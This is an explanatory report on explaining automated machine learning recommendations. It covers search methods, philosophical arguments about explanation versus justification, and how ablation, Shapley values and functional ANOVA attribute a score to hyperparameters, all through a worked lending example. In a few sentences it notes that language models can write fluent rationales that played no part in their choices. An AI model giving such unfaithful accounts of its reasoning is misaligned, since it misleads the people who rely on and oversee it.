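# Explaining the recommendations of automated machine learning: when an explanation justifies relying on them

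## What an AutoML system recommends and what can be explained about it

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software chooses and tunes a machine-learning model for a dataset with little human work. A machine-learning model learns from past cases to predict new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Before training, someone must decide how to prepare the data, which learning algorithm to use and how to set it, and these decisions strongly affect the quality of the predictions. An AutoML system makes these decisions by building many models, scoring each on data it was not trained on, and recommending the one with the best score.

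Early AutoML systems only tuned the settings of a single algorithm. More recent ones assemble the whole pipeline from raw data to prediction, including data cleaning and the construction of input features. Zöller, Titov and colleagues (2023) write in *XAutoML* that these systems can save experts time on tedious work and let people who know their own field well create models they could not build themselves. But they also describe AutoML as a black box that produces another black box. Users can see neither how the system searched for a pipeline nor how the resulting model works. Several research groups and companies have built tools to explain both.

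### How the search works

Suppose, for example, that a lender has records of 1,000 past loans. Each record holds facts about the borrower, such as income and existing debts, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender uses 800 loans for training and keeps 200 as validation data. It has an AutoML system try 100 configurations of one learning algorithm. A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model). With the default settings, the trained model predicts 160 of the 200 validation loans correctly, or 80%. The best of the 100 configurations gets 172 right, or 86%, and the system recommends it.

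Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe such a system as a function with four inputs: a dataset, a learning algorithm, a space of configurations to search, and a measure of performance. It outputs a configuration, λ̂, that estimates the best one in the space. For each configuration λ that it tries, the system trains a model and computes the model's error on the validation data, c(λ). It normally recommends the configuration with the lowest error among those it tried. In the lender's case that error is 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the defaults.

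The lender cares about the error on future loans, which c(λ) only estimates, from 200 cases. Holding back more loans would make the estimate less variable but leave fewer for training; a common rule of thumb is to train on two thirds of the data. Cross-validation eases this trade-off. It splits the data into several parts and, for each part, trains a model on the rest and scores it on that part, then averages the scores. However many parts there are, the winner's score probably overstates its performance, because the system picked it for having the highest validation score of 100. The search may even give up a good configuration for a worse one that scored higher by chance (overtuning). An unbiased estimate requires a test score from loans used in neither training nor the search.

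Systems differ mainly in how they choose what to try next. Random search draws a value for each hyperparameter by chance from a range that the user sets. This can work better than searching a regular grid, because often only a few hyperparameters matter. If only one of two hyperparameters has any effect, a three-by-three grid uses nine trials to test three values of it, while nine random draws test nine. There is nothing to explain about why a random search tried a given configuration, and the only reason for recommending it is its score.

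Bayesian optimization learns from the trials as it goes. After some initial configurations, the system fits a surrogate model, a cheap model that predicts the cost of configurations it has not tried and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. A formula then weighs the two. A popular one is the expected improvement, E[max(c_min − C(λ), 0)], where c_min is the lowest cost so far and C(λ) is the surrogate's uncertain prediction, treated as a normally distributed quantity. Say the lender's best error so far is 0.16. For configuration A the surrogate predicts 0.155 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and for configuration B it predicts 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The expected improvement is about 0.005 for A and 0.011 for B, so the system tries B next, although its predicted error is worse than the best already found. It trains the model, records the true validation score, refits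 the surrogate and repeats until the budget runs out. Why the system tried a configuration and why it recommends one are therefore different questions here. (Some versions recommend the configuration that the surrogate rates best instead of the best observed score, which smooths out some of the luck.)

A system can also base its recommendation on past datasets. *Explaining AutoClustering* (2026), which covers tools that sort data into groups, describes how each past dataset becomes one example, summarized by a list of descriptors, and a model learns to map the descriptors to a pipeline. If the lender's loan table is small and has few columns, such a system might propose what worked on similar tables. A full explanation would then have to include which similarities between the datasets influenced the recommendation.

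Language models now do the same work by writing code. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues, 2026), a language model first writes four complete pipelines as Python programs. It then writes twelve variations on the best of them in each of eight rounds, for 100 candidates in total. The system scores each candidate on a fifth of the training data, held out for validation, and evaluates only the final choice on the test data. The loop is familiar, but the language model is no longer limited to a predefined list of components.

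How well such agents perform depends on the task and on when they were tested. In spring 2026, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave an agent and several classical methods 24 hours each to tune a small language model. The agent could rewrite the training code freely, and with Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of the time, it nearly matched the best classical method. That autumn, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, tested newer agents on 24 datasets about the condition of machines, from bearings to aircraft engines. On average, the strongest agent reduced error by 43% relative to a fixed baseline, and the AutoML systems reduced it by less than half as much. Unlike older systems, agents can also give a rationale for their choices in words.

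### Data, search, model, prediction

"Explain this recommendation" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one may be useless for another.

It can be a question about the data, such as where the 1,000 records come from or what each column means. The lender's records cover only people it decided to lend to, so they are a poor guide to applicants it would have turned away. Such questions can also reveal leakage, which is the use, in training or testing, of information that will not be available when the model is in use. Chen and colleagues mention a well-known collection of bearing recordings in which pieces of the same recording end up in both training and test data, which inflates accuracy. The lender's table might have a column for the number of reminder letters sent, which would predict default very well but is always zero when somebody applies for a loan.

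A question about the search concerns the 100 trials. *DeepCAVE* (Segel, Graf and colleagues, 2025) presents a program for answering such questions. The program treats a search as a list of trials, each with its configuration, score, computing budget and random seed. It charts how the best score improved over time, which regions of the space the search covered and which hyperparameters made the most difference. The lender might learn that the learning rate mattered a great deal and the other settings hardly at all. The charts don't show how the model uses information about borrowers, such as their postcodes.

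A lender may need an explanation of the chosen model, such as a ranking of its inputs by overall influence, or of one prediction, such as why the model rejected a particular applicant. A feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each input a share of the credit or blame, often using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a loan that the applicant would have got with an income $5,000 higher.

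In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) criticize most research on explainable AI for concentrating on the model's output. They would also explain the data, how the analyst set up the problem, the learning process and the model's quality. Their criticism applies especially to AutoML, because the user made few of the earlier choices and may not know that they were made.

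### Who is asking

A data scientist wants to check and improve the model. Paterakis and colleagues give "Is the model calibrated?" as a typical question. For the lender, this means checking whether about 90% of the loans that the model gives a 90% chance of repayment are repaid. A domain expert, here the loan officer who will use the predictions, is more likely to ask "Is the model good?"

Zöller and colleagues asked 36 people, a mix of data scientists, domain experts and AutoML researchers, to rank 24 kinds of information by how important each was for establishing trust in AutoML. Nearly everyone put the model's performance first, with explanations of its behaviour next. The groups differed significantly on only eight of the 24 items. Domain experts cared more about what the columns in the data mean and less about comparing pipelines, while AutoML researchers cared more than the others about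 how the search had picked its candidates. The ranking shows what information people say they want, but not whether having it would help them judge a model better.

An imagined case from the same paper illustrates the gap. A physician with no training in machine learning has an AutoML system build a model of cardiovascular risk, and the system reports 87% validation accuracy. The explanations show that the patient's sex is the second most important input to the best model. The physician disagrees with this and chooses the second-best model, in which chest pain during exercise ranks second instead. Zöller and colleagues present this as the tool working as intended. But standard medical risk scores for heart disease include sex, so the physician may have rejected a sound model because it didn't match an expectation.

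The applicant never sees the AutoML system and did not choose to deal with it. Huang and Grote separate two things that an applicant may want from an explanation. One is recourse, which is guidance on what to change so that the next application succeeds. The other is a basis for contesting the decision already made, such as evidence that the lender had the wrong income on file. Neither requires an account of the 100 configurations. Huang and Grote hold that the developers and the lender are responsible for showing that the model is fit for use, because ordinary applicants lack the expertise to check it.

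### Explanation and justification, trust and reliance

In this report, an explanation is an account of how a model produced an output, or of how a system came to recommend a model. A justification is a set of reasons to think that an output is correct, or that a decision based on it is acceptable. If a man picks a restaurant because its sign caught his eye, the sign explains his choice. A clean kitchen and good food would justify the choice, even though they played no part in it. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, similarly define a justification as good reasons for a decision and an explanation as the actual reasons. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, also takes a justification to show why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how it was reached. However, *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) lists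 authors who treat the two words as synonyms. Asking for an explanation is different from asking for a justification, though philosophers disagree about how far the first can supply the second.

For the lender, "this configuration got 172 of 200 validation loans right, more than any other" explains the recommendation, and does so completely if the system simply takes the top score. Huang and Grote divide justification into an epistemic part, whether the model is reliable, and a moral part, which includes whether it treats people fairly. The validation result is some evidence about reliability, but it doesn't show whether it is acceptable to refuse people credit based on the inputs the model uses.

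An explanation can also be false. An employee who overslept might blame a traffic jam that really happened, and the manager might believe it, but the jam is not why the employee was late. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually caused the output or the choice. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

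The distinction matters a good deal for language models, which can write fluent explanations whether or not they are true. In *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then pick the next configuration from a list. The training rewarded the model for picking the best candidate and for presenting its reasoning in the right format, but not directly for giving the reasons that produced the pick.

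An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the system arrived at its answer, but users would still do better with them, because highlighted punctuation would warn them not to rely on a wrong answer.

Trust is an attitude of confidence, and reliance is acting on a recommendation. A nervous flyer who boards the plane relies on the pilot without much trust, while someone who believes a forecast of dry weather but still packs an umbrella trusts the forecast without fully relying on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review how researchers measure trust and reliance and warn against inferring one from the other. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following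 advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance.

The lender must decide whether to rely on two kinds of recommendation. The AutoML system recommends a model, and that model recommends whether to lend to each applicant. An officer who had followed the model on all 200 validation loans would have been right 172 times and wrong 28 times. That is a decent record, but following the model every time is not appropriate reliance in Raees and Papangelis's sense, because the officer would have done nothing to distinguish the 28 wrong recommendations from the right ones.

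Suppose the software also gives a faithful explanation of its recommendation: most of the gain from 80% to 86% came from a lower learning rate. The lender then knows why this configuration scored higher than the other 99. Does that explanation also give the lender a reason to use the model?

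## Philosophical arguments about explanation and justification

Knowing that a lower learning rate produced most of the gain gives the lender very little reason to use the model. If the loan table had contained the leaked column of reminder letters, a lower learning rate might have raised the validation score just as well, and the model would still have been useless for new applicants. To get from an explanation to a reason for reliance, one has to assume more. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

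1. The explanation is faithful.
2. What it reveals counts in favour of the output being right.
3. The person relying on the output can tell whether it does.

If all three premises hold, the person has a reason to rely on the output, though perhaps not a sufficient one. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

Suppose a loan officer reads in the software's explanation that the model approved an applicant because of a steady income and no missed payments. The officer knows these are good signs, but the model actually based its approval on the applicant's postcode. The officer may still have good grounds for making this loan, if the income and payment record are as stated. But the explanation is no evidence that the model picks good borrowers, and the next applicant it approves may have neither a steady income nor a clean payment record.

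A faithful explanation can also reveal something that doesn't support the output. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) discusses a neural network that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training photographs generally stood in snow. Researchers discovered this with LIME, a program that explains one prediction of a complicated model by fitting a simple model to its behaviour on similar inputs. Snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, so the explanation was a reason not to rely on the network. The same premise is false of the lender's learning rate, which counts neither for nor against the model.

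The third premise fails for the imagined physician who rejected the better heart-disease model because it relied on the patient's sex, which is a real risk factor. If the explanation was faithful, the physician should have taken it as a reason to accept the model.

### Looking inside the algorithm or at its record

Philosophers disagree about whether justification has to come from explanations. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a common view that people become justified in believing an algorithm's output by seeing how the algorithm produced it. Durán's definition requires that someone show, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and that the person have reasons to believe that this was the path. For example, BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers for drugs, suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible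 treatment for COVID-19. A chart of the links it followed shows that baricitinib blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells. On this view, the chart justifies researchers in believing the suggestion.

The definition covers only the first of the three premises, because it requires the path to be the real one but not a good one. Durán's main example against the view relies on this omission. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original network had found a real pattern. One could show which distances between the eyes and which curves of the mouth drove each classification. Durán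 argues that this would still not justify believing that anyone is a criminal, and that defending an output by pointing to the functions that produced it is circular.

The example also gives some support to defenders of explanations, because anyone who learned that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would have a strong reason to ignore the network. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender could use an explanation to show that the network overlooked what matters scientifically.

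Durán's alternative is computational reliabilism. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (2019), an earlier paper on computer simulations by Durán and Nico Formanek, illustrates the idea with an espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine is also a reason to expect the next one to be good. Similarly, the lender's configuration that came top out of 100 may owe some of its 172 correct predictions to luck.

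Durán defines reliability as a tendency to get things right over a suitable range of cases, which requires more than good past results. People have to infer it from what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some are technical, such as low error rates, careful data collection and tests on unfamiliar data. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, had poorly tested software, cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism. Other indicators concern whether experts built established knowledge into the algorithm. The face classifier fails this test because it was not based on anything known about why people commit crimes. The rest come from outside scrutiny, such as debate and attempts at replication. After BenevolentAI suggested baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug might leave some patients exposed to other viruses, and the team behind the suggestion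 largely accepted the point.

On this account the lender can ignore the learning rate, but it has many other questions to ask, such as how the model scores on loans the search never used, who recorded the repayments and how, and whether experienced loan officers agree with the definition of default. The validation score is one technical indicator. Durán warns that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing data and hyperparameters to suit, and an AutoML search consists mostly of choosing hyperparameters to raise a score.

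Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. The view also seems to depend more on knowledge of an algorithm's inner workings than its definition suggests, because somebody has to look inside the algorithm to find out whether it embodies accepted knowledge. Perhaps nobody has done so when software assembled the pipeline.

### Whether the record covers the next case

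Even if all the indicators are good, they come from past cases, and the loan officer must decide a new one. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that justification depends on reliability where people use the model, which is often lower than its accuracy on curated test data. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgements.

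Buijsman's *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* argues against measuring reliability over all possible inputs, because an AI system is typically reliable over a substantial local range and unreliable outside it. But it is hard to say how local the range should be. Suppose that 180 of the lender's 200 validation loans went to employees and 20 to self-employed people, and that the model was right about 162 of the employees and 10 of the self-employed. It is 86% accurate overall, 90% accurate for employees and 50% accurate for the self-employed. The 50% figure is the most relevant to a self-employed applicant, but it rests on only 20 cases. Narrowing the group further, to self-employed bakers under 30, might leave one case or none.

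Explanations can help settle which record applies. Learning that the model relies heavily on years with the current employer gives the officer a reason to doubt its predictions for the self-employed, even before any of their loans have gone bad. The wolf classifier would have stayed highly accurate as long as the wolves stood in snow, and users who know that it relies on the snow can tell where it will stop being accurate. So even someone who accepts computational reliabilism can use explanations as evidence about where a model is reliable.

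A track record also gives little information to the person affected by a decision. As Huang and Grote note, reliability is a property of the model as a whole, while someone who contests a refusal is asking about one decision. A refused applicant who learns that the model is right 86% of the time still doesn't know whether it was right about them.

### Reasons that support a decision

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that people don't need to know how an algorithm works inside, but they ask for more than reliability. They argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for using an algorithm ethically, and that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and regulators behind it. To show that understanding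 isn't sufficient, they imagine an algorithm that patients would trust less if they understood it. It manages a queue for donated organs and is simple, transparent and otherwise fair, but it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

Both examples work, but neither shows that we can do without explanations. Paracetamol has decades of use behind it, while the lender's model has a record of only 200 loans. Without the explanation, patients in the organ queue would have kept trusting an algorithm they shouldn't have trusted.

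Babic and colleagues propose distinguishing explanation from justification in terms of motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeals judge, for example, normally reviews the reasons in the trial judge's opinion without investigating what actually moved the trial judge, except in a case such as bribery.

Babic and colleagues argue that tools such as LIME give neither the real reasons for a recommendation nor morally relevant ones. LIME's simple model doesn't give the real reasons because it matches the complicated model only near a single case, and the fitting procedure isn't designed to find morally relevant ones. At a 2022 panel described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared such explanations to a court clerk's saying that a judge denied a prisoner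 parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. Babic and colleagues instead want people to show that the expected benefits and harms of using the algorithm are distributed acceptably among those affected. For a kidney queue, this means arguing about need, the chance of a successful transplant, and whether race should ever count.

Some defenders of justifiability go further and hold that it serves every purpose of transparency at least as well as transparency itself does. They imagine a second program that writes an argument for each recommendation, whether or not the argument reflects how the first program reached it. For example, a system might recommend palliative care over chemotherapy to a cancer patient for whom sharing food with his community is most of what makes life worth living. It does so partly because of his ethnicity, which happens to correlate with such preferences.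 It would help him a great deal to learn that chemotherapy would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, whereas learning about the role of ethnicity would not help him and might lead him to reject good advice.

They treat fairness and contestability in the same way. Suppose the lender tells one applicant that a credit score of 680 is too low, while it approves similar applicants at 670. The refusal letter looks reasonable on its own, and the unfairness shows only when someone compares the reasons given across many decisions. To make a good complaint, an applicant needs to show that the refusal fails a proper standard, and the model's inner workings are irrelevant to that. As for trust, a wrong recommendation should be harder to defend without a false fact or a bad inference, so an expert who checks the program's arguments can catch mistakes.

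One objection is that only a system's reliability matters. If a system that is right 99% of the time disagrees with one that is right 80% of the time, the objection goes, people should follow the better one, however well the other argues. The defenders reply that a good argument can show that this is one of the 1% of cases where the better system is wrong. They are right, but people would then have to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The defenders admit that people are imperfect at this and treat it as a separate, practical question. For somebody deciding whether to rely on a recommendation, it is the same question as whether the third premise is true.

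They also accept a surprising consequence of their view, that lending can be fair even when the model holds one ethnic group to a higher standard. Suppose the lender's stated minimum score is 700, but the model's hidden minimum for one ethnic group is 710, and by chance nobody in that group scores between the two. They consider this lending fair because the officer acted on the stated standard. They add that if an applicant from that group did score between the two, the officer would notice that the refusal didn't fit the standard. But a busy officer might not notice, and a lender deciding whether to keep the model would surely want to know about the hidden rule beforehand.

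Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, focus on the person who receives the decision. On their account, an explanation should help that person understand the decision, and a justification should make the decision acceptable to them. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished several ways in which action can be rational, and on the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, for whom an argument succeeds by winning the audience's reasoned agreement. The result is four models, each of which can serve either purpose. Applied to a refused loan, they look like this:

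| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The model combined income and missed payments into a risk score. | The model meets accepted standards of accuracy. |
| Norm-oriented | The designers capped repayments at a third of income to comply with a lending rule. | The refusal complies with the rule, whether or not the designers had it in mind. |
| Expressive | The designers cared more about avoiding losses than about winning customers. | The refusal protects the applicant from unpayable debt, which the applicant also wants to avoid. |
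| Communicative | The officer answers questions until the applicant understands the score. | The officer and the applicant argue about whether the refusal is right. |

Their case study of French university admissions shows how a justification can fail to address people's objections. The education ministry defends its national matching system, Parcoursup, as technically sound and legal. Rejected applicants mostly don't dispute this. They believe that good students deserve a place on the course of their choice, and want to know why they didn't get one.

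Acceptance is a risky test, however, because people can accept bad reasons. Tajouri and colleagues themselves describe a company whose filter rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it wants to support the local economy. This reason may satisfy the applicants while hiding discrimination that an explanation of how the filter works would expose.

### Why the person who decides may need the system's reasons

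Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, base their case for explanations on blame. When a decision wrongs someone, it is desirable that somebody answer for it, partly because people take more care when they can expect blame. The developers are often poor candidates, because they may have been unable to foresee the particular output and may have built the best system anyone could. That leaves the person who acts on the recommendation. But people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Someone who flips a light switch and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for flipping the switch but not for the death.

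In their main example, a personnel manager named Herbert rejects April, a Black woman, on the advice of a hiring system. The system is biased, but it is accredited, and Herbert has no reason to suspect it. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could change that by showing that the recommendation depended on April's college, hobbies and postcode. Herbert might then notice that the college is historically Black and start checking how the system ranked similar candidates.

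The argument is strongest when the person and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert puts April among the top three candidates because of her experience, her grades and a foreign language, but the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with exactly these qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell which, and Baum and colleagues conclude that following either the system or his own judgment would be arbitrary. Unexplained advice is therefore pointless when the system agrees with Herbert, and he can't use it responsibly when it disagrees.

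One reply is that Herbert could go by track records. Baum and colleagues grant this where the records are known and clearly differ, but add that they are often similar, or hard to establish for a task like picking the best applicant. The lender is in a better position because it can check whether loans were repaid. Suppose an officer predicts 160 of the 200 validation loans correctly, against the model's 172, and the two disagree on 50. Exactly one of them is right about each of those 50, so the model is right on 31 and the officer on 19. The officer therefore has a reason to side with the model when they disagree. Their agreement is also informative, since they are both right on 141 of the other 150 loans, or 94%, which is higher than either's overall accuracy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that evidence that people and AI systems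 do better together can itself serve as a reliability indicator. But an officer who always deferred to the model would give up 19 correct judgements, and could not identify them from the track records.

Reasons could help here. Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements about the facts from disagreements about what the facts support. If the model used the wrong income, the officer can correct it. If the income is not in dispute but the model gives more weight to a recent job change than the officer does, the officer can ask whether that weight makes sense for this applicant. To help with this, the explanation must report what actually contributed to the output, though it may simplify.

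Babic and colleagues doubt that current tools can supply such reasons. Another problem is proxies, inputs that merely correlate with what matters. Herbert is right to be suspicious of a recommendation that uses April's postcode, but the same suspicion would lead him to distrust good advice that uses the cancer patient's ethnicity. The responsibility argument therefore works best when the model's inputs are themselves the considerations that a sensible person would weigh, such as income and existing debts.

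Zerilli defends a more modest kind of explanation, which treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals. The approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli argues that such explanations are often sufficient for judging whether a decision is justified, because they are short enough to understand and can be checked. If the stated beliefs capture a system's behaviour, they can also be used to predict what it does with new inputs. One American tool for predicting reoffending used 137 variables, yet researchers could predict its scores from little more than age and the number of previous convictions.

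Zerilli adds an argument from parity. When a town council bans tall buildings, people ask for the two or three considerations that influenced the majority and judge those. They don't ask for brain scans of the council members. Zerilli argues that the same kind of explanation should normally be enough when machines take over such decisions. Zerilli also thinks it is safer to trust the reasons a machine gives than those a person gives, because machines have no ulterior motives. That is plausible for the classifiers Zerilli had in mind, but less so for language models, which can generate reasons that played no part in their recommendations.

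Zerilli claims only that an explanation lets someone who already knows the field judge a decision, not that it makes the decision right. So Zerilli relaxes the first premise, since the explanation only has to track the system's behaviour, but keeps the third in full. Sometimes even experts can't judge a decision from such an explanation. One model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. The pattern was real, but the likely cause was that hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, so sending them home because of the prediction would have put them in danger. In such cases people need to know why the pattern exists as well as what the model has learned, and Zerilli accepts that nobody can yet explain some patterns.

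An explanation of this kind for an AutoML search is that the system acted as if it believed low learning rates score better and wanted the highest validation score. We can use this to predict which configurations the system will try next. It also makes clear that the system's goal is a high score, whereas the lender's goal is to make good loans.

### Believing a forecast and accepting a decision

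Most of these arguments don't distinguish reasons to believe a prediction from reasons to accept a decision based on it. Durán's reliability indicators mainly support beliefs, while Babic and colleagues are mainly concerned with decisions. Their example is a model that predicts when a patient will die. No matter how accurate the model is or how well it is explained, someone still has to decide whether to tell the patient.

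An accurate forecast of default doesn't settle whether a lender should refuse the loan. Suppose the model correctly gives an applicant a 30% chance of default. If a repaid loan earns the lender $1,500 and a default costs $6,000, lending to such applicants loses $750 on average (0.7 × 1,500 − 0.3 × 6,000), and the lender has a reason to refuse. If a public guarantee cuts the cost of a default to $2,000, the same loan earns $450 on average. The forecast is the same in both cases, and so is any explanation of it. These calculations also don't settle whether it is fair to count an applicant's postcode against them, or whether a lender should accept some losses to serve people whom other banks turn away.

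Tajouri and colleagues argue that telling applicants their income is below the minimum explains a refusal, but that applicants may reasonably ask who set the minimum and why. European data-protection guidance quoted in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) similarly calls for an explanation of both which data are behind a profile and why they are relevant.

Whoever chooses what an AutoML system's validation score measures has already made part of the decision. Suppose the recommended configuration's 28 errors are 20 loans to people who default and 8 refusals of people who would have repaid. At $6,000 for each default and $1,500 for each lost customer, these errors cost $132,000. Another configuration makes 32 errors, 8 defaults and 24 lost customers, which cost $84,000. The system recommends the first because it scores configurations by the number of correct predictions,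 regardless of what each error costs. The lender would not learn this from an explanation that covered only the hyperparameters.

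## How explanations of a search are calculated and what they leave out

Most tools for explaining a search cover only the hyperparameters. They take the scores from the search and divide the credit for a good score among the hyperparameters. Several methods do this, and they can give different results for the same search.

Suppose the lender's recommended configuration differs from the default in two settings. It has a lower learning rate and a greater tree depth, which is the number of yes-or-no questions about a borrower that the model may ask in a row. Making each change alone, and then both together, gives these results on the 200 validation loans:

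| Learning rate | Tree depth | Loans right | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | default | 160 | 0.80 |
| new | default | 168 | 0.84 |
| default | new | 162 | 0.81 |
| new | new | 172 | 0.86 |

The system needed only the last row to make its recommendation. It may never have trained the models in the two middle rows, in which case somebody has to train them or estimate their scores.

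### From the default to the recommended settings

The simplest method changes one configuration into the other, one setting at a time. Fawcett and Hoos (2016), in *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation*, start from the default. In each round, they test switching each remaining setting separately to its recommended value and keep the switch that helps most. In the lender's case, the first round compares 0.84 with 0.81 and keeps the new learning rate, for a gain of 0.04. The second round adds the new depth, for a gain of 0.02.

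Fawcett and Hoos applied this to programs that solve hard logic, optimization and planning problems and have between 26 and 76 settings. In all five of their test cases, changing at most four settings produced more than 95% of the improvement, so a developer could have left the rest alone. But the walk can take a lot of computing time. With 25 changed settings, it requires testing up to 25 × 26 / 2 = 325 configurations, and running each one on 1,000 problems for 30 seconds per problem would take 112 days of computing. Biedenkapp et al. (2017), in *Efficient Parameter Importance Analysis via Ablation with Surrogates*, made the analysis between 33 and 14,727 times faster by replacing the runs with predictions from a model fitted to the records of the search.

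The credit also depends on the order of the steps. If the lender changes the depth first, the depth is credited with 0.01 and the learning rate with 0.05. The problem is worse for settings that improve the score only in combination. If each change alone had left the score at 0.80 and the two together had raised it to 0.86, whichever change came second would have been credited with the whole gain.

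Shapley values solve this by averaging over all the orders. The learning rate adds 0.04 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.045. The depth adds 0.01 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second, so its value is 0.015. The two values add up to the full gain of 0.06. Of the 12 additional loans predicted correctly, the learning rate gets credit for 9 and the depth for 3.

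For n settings, the Shapley value of setting i is

φ(i) = Σ [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)] / (n · C(n − 1, |T|)),

where the sum runs over every group T of the other settings, v(T) is the score with the settings in T at their recommended values and the rest at their defaults, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of groups of that size. It is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, settings that contribute equally get equal shares, a setting that never changes the score gets nothing, and if someone adds up the scores from two datasets, the shares add up too.

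An average can hide how the settings work together. Here the two changes together improve the score by 0.86 − 0.84 − 0.81 + 0.80 = 0.01 more than the sum of their separate improvements. The Shapley values split this interaction equally, so the learning rate's 0.045 is its separate effect of 0.04 plus half of the 0.01. Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, present a program that can report such interactions separately. On four collections of tuning problems, they found that effects involving no more than three settings at a time accounted for almost all the differences in performance. These calculations require the score of every combination of changes. Ten changed settings have 1,024 combinations, whereas the step-by-step walk needs at most 55 configurations.

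All of these numbers depend on the starting point. If the lender's data scientist had already been using the new learning rate, the comparison would start at 0.84, and the learning rate would get no credit and the depth 0.02. Both answers are correct, but a large share for the learning rate may only mean that the software came with a poor default.

### Variation across the whole search

Ablation compares two configurations. *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) instead estimates how much each setting matters whatever the values of the others. It uses functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits the variation in scores across the entire search space into a part for each setting and each combination of settings.

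For this calculation, treat the lender's four configurations as the whole space. Their average score is 0.8275. First, average over the depths. The default learning rate then scores 0.805 and the new one 0.850, so each is 0.0225 away from the overall average. Squaring that gives a variance of 0.000506 for the learning rate. The same steps give 0.000056 for the depth. What remains is the interaction, with 0.000006, and the three parts add up to the total variance V of 0.000569. The importance of a setting, or of a group of settings U, is its fraction of the total:

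F(U) = V(U) / V.

Functional ANOVA attributes 89% of the variance in the scores to the learning rate, 10% to the depth and 1% to their interaction. Shapley values give the learning rate 75% of the credit and the depth 25%. Both methods use the same four scores, but functional ANOVA squares the differences, which makes a large effect look larger.

Real search spaces have too many configurations to score them all, so Hutter and colleagues fit a random forest, a collection of decision trees that predicts the score of any configuration. Each tree divides the space into boxes and predicts one score for each. To average over the other settings, the program adds up the predictions for the relevant boxes, weighting each by how much of the space it covers. This is fast even with hundreds of settings. Hutter and colleagues found that a few settings usually account for most of the variation. The averages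 are exact only for the forest's predictions, but they will be close to the real averages if the forest's error is low across the space.

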